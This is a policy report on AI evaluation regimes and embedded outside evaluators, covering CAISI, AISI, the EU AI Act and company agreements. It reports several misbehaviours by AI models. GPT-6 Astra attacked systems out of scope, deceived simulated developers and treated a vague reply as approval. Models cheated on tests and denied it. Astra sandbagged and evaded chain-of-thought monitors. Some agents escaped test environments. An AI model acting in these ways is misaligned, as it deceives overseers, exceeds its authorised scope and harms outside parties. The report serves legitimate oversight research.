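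Testers report what they find, at least to the developer. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. OpenAI describes the episode in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and credits such collaboration with improving security. Testers have good reason to tell the developer about such flaws before the public, because attackers also read public reports.

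### What a state can add

Intelligence agencies know about attacks and defences that nobody has described in public. Weapons scientists know which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and so which kinds of help from a model would matter most. A government can use this knowledge to design tests while keeping the knowledge secret.

Governments pay their own testers, while private evaluators often rely on developers for free computing or future work. But a government tester that works by agreement still needs the developer's goodwill, because the developer can refuse access next time. The tester also depends on politicians for its budget.

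CAISI shows how serious the dependence on politicians can be. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

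Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that closer ties will bring CAISI more money. Either way, the end of publication is already a loss, because outsiders who can't read the results can't tell whether CAISI found no danger, found one and persuaded the company to fix it, or never ran the test.

### What the June 2026 order requires

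President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, places many requirements on federal agencies but none on developers. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because this threshold depends on capability rather than training compute, it could include a small but dangerous model. Outsiders may not learn which models qualify, since the process is classified.

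Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies and let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The company and the government then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences. A separate part of the order sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, which can act on the testers' discoveries.

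An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for the review. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the period to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Thirty days may be enough to run an existing test, but AISI needed five months to build its latest one.

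*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework by 4 August. More than a month later, the text was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order covers only cyber capabilities, leaving biological and chemical tests to CAISI's existing agreements. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, though Congress could still pass a law authorising either.

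### The European power to evaluate

The European AI Office can investigate general-purpose models without the developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the companies that provide these models, under Article 91 of the AI Act. If a company's response is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. In extreme cases the European Commission, which includes the Office, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

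So far the AI Office has relied on its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

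On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, a regulator that relies on companies' answers will miss the incidents that the companies miss.

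It would help if the European Commission tested the models itself, but in September it was still building secure environments for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also invited experts to a workshop on evaluations carried out inside companies. The EU therefore had the legal power to test models before it had the means. Britain has skilled testers, but they depend on the companies' consent.

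### Testing as a condition of deployment

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's weights, code and training data.

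A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, whether by selling access or by publishing the weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a fine of at least $1 million a day as large enough to hurt even the largest companies. That is doubtful if courts impose only the minimum. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so the minimum fine would cost it less than 4% of revenue, which makes the ban on deployment the greater threat.

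As Biometric Update describes the bill, a developer must comply with the programme but its model does not have to pass, so the bill would not create a licensing scheme. A company could apparently hand over its weights, receive an alarming risk report and still release the model. The department would have 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which might include licences. If tests suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would also have to develop options that could include nationalisation.

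Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, supports testing before deployment but calls it "not enough". He also wants reports of harm after release, which the bill does not fully provide.

| Arrangement | What the developer must do | Power to stop a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with CAISI and AISI | Only what it has agreed to | None | In operation; CAISI no longer publishes its research |
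| White House order of June 2026 | Nothing | None | Framework final since August |
| EU AI Act | Answer requests and allow evaluation | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Information requests under way; test environments planned |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in testing and hand over material on request | Ban on deployment without compliance | Not law |

### The British test of Claude Mythos Preview

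In April 2026 AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack computer networks. The tests began with short exercises in which the model had to find a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

Real attacks require many steps in sequence, so AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concludes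 that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

This finding was narrower than the headline result because the simulation had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

The test does not appear to have changed the release. Anthropic had already restricted access when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so AISI's results mainly gave outsiders a reason to believe the company's warning. A few weeks later, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI, by contrast, released its model generally. Epoch AI notes sceptics' point that no cyber catastrophe followed, even though GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. The British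 government had no power over either company's decision.

### The September tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tended to do as well as what it could do. The testers gave it security work inside a simulation and watched for attacks on software outside the permitted scope. They switched off the filters that would normally block such behaviour. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

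Astra sometimes used false identities to deceive simulated software developers. It often asked permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports.

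OpenAI's own test results were more favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both OpenAI's and AISI's results could be correct, because most coding tasks offer little reason to attack anyone, and a model could behave better in routine work but worse in the unusual situations that AISI created. This is a strong reason to let outsiders design some of the tests.

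The British result does not appear to have determined how OpenAI released Astra. By 7 August OpenAI had said, based on internal tests, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it had tightened its controls after the attack on Hugging Face. It began the release on 3 September. AISI had tested the model before the release but described these results publicly on 28 September, when customers were already using it.

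### What a failed attack does not prove

A successful attack shows that a model has a capability, but a failed one may show only that the testers made too few attempts. Suppose that a model can break into a certain network one time in 20, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails ten tests in a row is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The testers would therefore see no success about 60% of the time. An attacker who could afford 50 attempts would get in at least once with probability

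1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

A reassuring test result can also go out of date within weeks, as AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show. In April the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office systems, so the test did not show what it could do to the machinery. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI had tested by mid-May, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

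AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with modern defences and no deliberately planted attack route. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the fastest attempt at 5 hours and 18 minutes and its computing cost at about $50. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

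The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every attempt it completed. OpenAI had released that model almost three months earlier, although AISI switched off the public version's safeguards for its tests. Testing after release therefore matters even for a model that the government has already examined, because better tests can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

Tests can overstate a capability too. Zero Energy had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Models can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem. AISI found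 that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's behavior is harder to interpret if the model can detect that it is being tested. AISI called this the main limitation of its work on Astra, because the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation. A model might behave well because it expects to be watched, or attack more freely because the targets aren't real. The 29.2% figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what Astra would do on the open internet.

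A model could also hide what it can do by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to reveal misconduct in it. The experiment shows only that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but it still weakens any safety claim that rests mainly on poor test scores.

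People who build and run these tests disagree about how much such testing can still show. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, is more positive. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, he said there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for the sake of long-term goals, but that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings tested.

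More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous, so government testers need the same containment measures as the developers they examine. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its test systems and says more work remains.

### Models that nobody has released

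A test shortly before release comes too late for dangers that arise during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The White House framework lets a developer consult the government about a model under development, but the 30 days of access are counted back from the planned release to trusted partners. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would ban deployment "in interstate or foreign commerce", which may not cover a model kept inside the company.

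Governments could instead test when a model reaches a certain capability, or before employees may use it with access to important systems. OpenAI now runs its own alignment tests before internal use and can block a model that does badly. A government could ask to see those results or repeat the tests, but it would have to do this many times during a model's development, which would require a permanent presence at the company rather than a visit before each launch.

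After release, a government can examine an open-weight model from any country without the developer's help. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. AISI also compared two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use such tests to estimate how long they have to prepare.

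### Whether developers should need a licence

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before it trained or released a frontier model. The usual comparison is with medicines, where a drug company must run clinical trials under US Food and Drug Administration rules and cannot declare its own product safe. Hatheway uses this example to argue that products affecting millions of people need independent verification. A licence would also settle in advance who decides what happens after a bad test result, which neither British evaluation could do.

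Testing a frontier model differs from testing a medicine in several ways. A medicine is a fixed substance with a stated use, and researchers can count how many patients improve and how many suffer side effects. A frontier model has countless uses, its developer keeps changing it, and some users will try to make it cause harm. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. These differences make it harder to approve a model on good evidence, but also harder to trust a company that approves its own.

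The harm done by mistakes matters as much as the quality of the tests. Suppose that developers submit 20 models a year, of which 2 are dangerous. If testers detect 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, a licensing agency would refuse an average of 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones a year. These refusals would do more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model were more than about 1.1 times as harmful as withholding a harmless one. A model that could cause a catastrophe easily meets that condition, although this calculation ignores the harm from delaying the other models.

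If testers detected only 10% of dangerous models, however, 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models each year would reach the public with a government licence, which would create a false sense of security. This is a better objection to licensing than the complaint that it would refuse too many harmless models, because tests can easily miss a capability. An agency could reduce the danger by granting temporary licences and testing again after release.

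Another objection to licensing is that the agency, which has $10 million a year, no permanent director and informal reporting lines to the White House, could not credibly decide which companies may release their models. Before introducing licensing, the United States would have to give the agency more money, protect it by law from political pressure and require it to publish the reasons for its decisions.

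Requiring a licence to train a model would cover dangers that arise inside the company, but the agency would have no finished model to test, so it would have to judge the developer's security, its monitoring and its plans for stopping a training run. It could do this without predicting exactly what the model would learn, and a company that failed could fix the problems before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on computing.

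Europe's approach is less restrictive than requiring permission before release. A company can put a model on sale without approval, but the European Commission can later restrict or recall it. That works only while the developer controls the weights. The argument for prior permission is therefore strongest when a company plans to publish the weights of a frontier model, because no regulator can reverse publication.

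## Giving outside evaluators access inside the company

An outside evaluator can check a company's claims only against the evidence the company lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem and distinguishes three kinds of access. An evaluator with "black-box" access sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs. "White-box" access adds the model's weights and internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access adds the code, data, documents and internal test results behind the model. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised access well beyond queries, saying they would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and can see its internal systems.

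### What evaluators can check at each level of access

Anyone who can query a released model can test its safeguards. If a company claims that its chatbot won't explain how to culture a pathogen, any user can try to get it to do so.

Evaluators, like government testers, need a version of a model without safeguards to check a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. They need this version before release if their findings are to affect the release. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. The raw version is useful because an edited chain of thought could leave out the passage in which the model identified the task as a test.

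Suppose that the company instead claims that its safety training removed a dangerous ability and did not merely teach the model to conceal it. Evaluators then need to work with the weights, because they can fine-tune the model on a few related examples and see whether the ability returns. The model's internals also help them find inputs that defeat a safeguard. Take an attack that is 20 tokens long and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are

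20 × 100,000 = 2 million

ways to change one token. With queries alone, an evaluator has to try the changes one at a time. With the weights, a single calculation that runs backwards through the network gives a rough estimate of the effect of all 2 million, and the evaluator can try the most promising. Evaluators can also look for internal signals that appear when a model recognises a test, suppress them, and see whether the model behaves worse. None of this requires a copy of the weights. Casper's group describes an arrangement in which the evaluator's programs run on the developer's computers and the weights never leave.

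Evaluators need the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, to determine which behaviour the developer rewarded, because even the final weights don't show this. For example, a model might lie in 8% of tests halfway through training and in none at the end. The training records might show that the lying stopped when the developer began to reward honesty, or when it began to punish the lies its monitor detected. Punishing only those lies could have taught the model to lie in ways the monitor would miss.

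Evaluators need access to documents, staff and internal messages to check a company's claims about itself, such as that it followed its safety framework or that its staff know of no serious problem they haven't disclosed. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR could also read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions.

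Internal messages can contain information that is missing from documents and formal interviews. An evaluator can ask for a document only if they know it exists, but if they can search the company's chat system, they might find out that engineers switched off a monitor for a weekend and never wrote it up.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match him and to give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI added a few days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

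The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. NPR reported that the one-page Accord contains four safety measures, one of which commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. This is much less than Altman pledged for OpenAI. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no rules about what evaluators may see or publish. A company could therefore comply by hiring one evaluator for one narrow task.

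Evaluators proposed their own minimum conditions for access. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The companies' first negotiating position was very different. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

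On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### The agreements of October and November

Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

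OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

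Anthropic's terms in the table come from Clubic and from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI's terms come from Mother Jones, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, and the blogger thezvi, who quotes the parties' announcements at length. The entries on payment to METR come from METR's *Featured Research*. A dash marks a term these sources don't give.

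| Agreement | People | Duration | Systems seen | Staff interviews | Payment | Right to publish | Power to redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | 6 | — | Most internal tools; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | None, but free use of models | Yes, without approval | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute cuts in public |
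| OpenAI and Apollo Research | 6 | 4 months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others on request | — | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence; not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | — | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | — | None, but free use of models | Yes, after redaction | Confidential information |
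| OpenAI and Transluce | — | 6 weeks; about 8 more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | — | Yes, except on models used only internally | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | Model internals during training runs | — | — | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main readers | Confidential information |

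Goodfire's work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it provides the weakest scrutiny of the five because its main purpose is to tell OpenAI's researchers what to fix. thezvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned down the offer.

There is little evidence yet of what any of these teams can find. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but the summaries don't identify the embedded team as the author of either. The first review came out five days after the announcement, so METR may have done most of the work under older terms. If the assessors at OpenAI started on the day of the signing, Transluce's six weeks would end on 28 December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. METR and OpenAI have also agreed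 in principle to a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't agreed on its scope.

### Who controls the report

The rules on what evaluators may publish have changed several times in 2026, sometimes for the worse. Four companies gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, and none of them had the right to approve the report as a whole. A month later, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

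That summer METR and Redwood Research each embedded one researcher at OpenAI for a trial from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, but the public got only a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two nonprofits could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the summary leaves out something important.

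Anthropic's agreement with METR protects the evaluator's freedom to publish much better. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require cuts only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, without revealing the removed text (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

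OpenAI has also given up its power to hide redactions from readers, at least in its agreement with Apollo. It may remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish an employee's remark, such as an engineer's statement that a monitor was off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report.

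This rule has a reasonable basis, since engineers can be wrong and a careless remark could end up in a headline. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence it is otherwise least able to control. If an engineer's memory is the only record of what happened, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and Apollo can then report only that it asked and OpenAI declined.

If METR and Anthropic disagreed over a redaction, the public would have only METR's word that the cut was unjustified and Anthropic's word that it was necessary. An arbiter whom both sides trusted with the full text could settle the dispute, but accounts of their agreement mention none. There has been little to dispute so far. In its updated review of the February risk report, done under earlier terms, METR said the text contained no specific redactions at Anthropic's request.

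The ban on sharing architecture details could be more serious than any redaction, because METR can't write about what it never sees. Many safety claims rely on monitors that read a model's chain of thought. If a new design let the model do more of its reasoning in internal states that never become text, those monitors would catch less, and the first sign of this might be in the architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. So METR depends on Anthropic's permission to learn about architecture, much as OpenAI's assessors depend on OpenAI's.

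Most of Anthropic's evaluators also don't get METR's terms. Anthropic has set up three tiers:

- At the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can criticise.
- The third adds access like an employee's, and METR is the only organisation there.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic says that new evaluators start at this lower tier so that it can see whether they keep secrets and do competent work. A trial period is sensible, but for now Anthropic can block SecureBio's findings on one of the most dangerous subjects in the report.

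### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman himself described. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out to Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack, and that only two seemed to be allowed to interview staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, so the employee could hardly use that route to report a problem quietly.

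Mother Jones reports that OpenAI also approves the individual members of several of the teams and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it proposed in October, which would have included access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

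As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. I would have put this gap first.

 The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex turned on exactly that question.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October have also criticised the agreements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why there was any need to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Another, Tomek Korbak, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

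OpenAI answers that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this access includes source code, model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems.

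The access may be deep enough for the questions OpenAI has agreed to. Apollo, for example, will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Checkpoints and training records are the right evidence for the first claim, and an ordinary employee might not have access to them.

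The point about standards is weaker. No binding standard exists, but several evaluation organisations had already adopted a set of minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, and METR and the signatories of the open letter had published proposals. OpenAI had written its own guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), in the hope of informing standards in the field. Altman's promise was also defined by what employees can see, which OpenAI already knows, so it didn't need an industry standard to give six outsiders the same access. Anthropic came close to giving outsiders that level of access about a month after Amodei's essay.

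OpenAI said the November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, and they plausibly do. thezvi notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and hopes the programme will be a step towards fulfilling it.

### Small teams and large companies

Even unrestricted access would leave evaluators with far more material than they could read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who have decades of established procedure to draw on. Anthropic had compared METR's team to bank examiners but admitted that the comparison was imperfect.

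An invented example gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose that a training run leaves a million transcripts of a model's behaviour, of which 50 show it tampering with a monitor. An evaluator who reads 10,000 transcripts at random will find at least one of the 50 with probability

1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

To raise this to 95%, the evaluator would have to read about 60,000. Six people reading 100 a day each would need 100 working days, or nearly five months, with no time for other work.

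Evaluators can do better than this by searching for suspicious actions, or by having AI agents read the transcripts first. METR and Redwood relied heavily on agents to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but warned that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A model might also hide its misconduct in ways that a search based on earlier cases would miss. Staff interviews help partly because an engineer who has spent months on a training run can tell an evaluator where to look.

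Embedding evaluators in the company gives them more time. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days for its tests, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A team already inside the company can learn the company's systems between releases and start testing while a model is still in training.

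Access also takes up the developer's time. Researchers answer questions, engineers set up accounts and prepare data, and lawyers check reports for secrets. The people best able to help an evaluator are often working on the same safety problems, so helping takes some time away from safety work. A permanent team probably takes up less staff time per question than a series of visitors, each of whom needs the same explanations.

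### Leaks and accidents

The most dangerous thing an evaluator could leak is a copy of the weights, but companies can prevent this fairly easily by having evaluators work on company machines. In the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the two researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the premises.

An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models will still know it when working at another, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic separates the METR team evaluating it from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Evaluators also have to protect the information on their own computers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

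Reuters reports that two further precautions are under discussion: having company employees observe evaluators as they work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at its rivals at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but interviews would no longer be private with an observer in the room. The ban on working at two companies at once would be more tolerable if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations, because the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, and fewer still have the skills to examine a frontier model.

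A powerful model can also do damage while an outsider is testing it, as AISI's cyber test in the summer showed. AISI told OpenAI about the problem nine days after the test began, and OpenAI's response included conditions for stopping a test and clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Moving the tests inside the company would make one organisation responsible for containing the model, though it would not remove the danger, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

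### Dependence on the host

The companies signed all five agreements voluntarily. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR has disclosed that free use of models and work on unreleased ones "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. METR and Redwood said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected how they drafted and what they redacted in the Hugging Face investigation.

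Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have used such ties to question whether METR is independent. Sacks points to the links between Anthropic and the AI safety movement from which METR came. METR replies that it takes no funding from the large developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it would survive if any one company stopped cooperating. But it couldn't get the lost access elsewhere, because only Anthropic, for example, can let it examine an unreleased Claude model.

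The most useful protection is probably to make it public when a company withdraws access. If evaluators are free to say that a company ended an agreement early or refused an interview, customers and legislators can learn from that. This works only if the agreement publicly states the expected access and duration, which the announcements in October and November did unevenly.

### When the EU Code requires outside evaluators

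Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, says that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The EU comes closest to having such laws. Its AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept a stricter rule.

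Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The company is exempt if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already gone through the Code's process. It is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

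The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are so scarce. A developer that offers four days' work at short notice may well find nobody qualified to take it, so the requirement to search early is important. The AI Office would have to check when the search began and what terms the company offered, as well as whether anyone accepted.

After release, a signatory must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model's most capable public version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought these versions produce. The exception for comparably safe models also applies here. This access lets evaluators check what a model can do without its safeguards, but it doesn't entitle anyone to search internal messages or interview staff. Anthropic could end METR's employee-like access and still meet the Code's rules on outside evaluation,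 as long as other qualified evaluators tested its models.

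## Auditing compliance and keeping auditors independent

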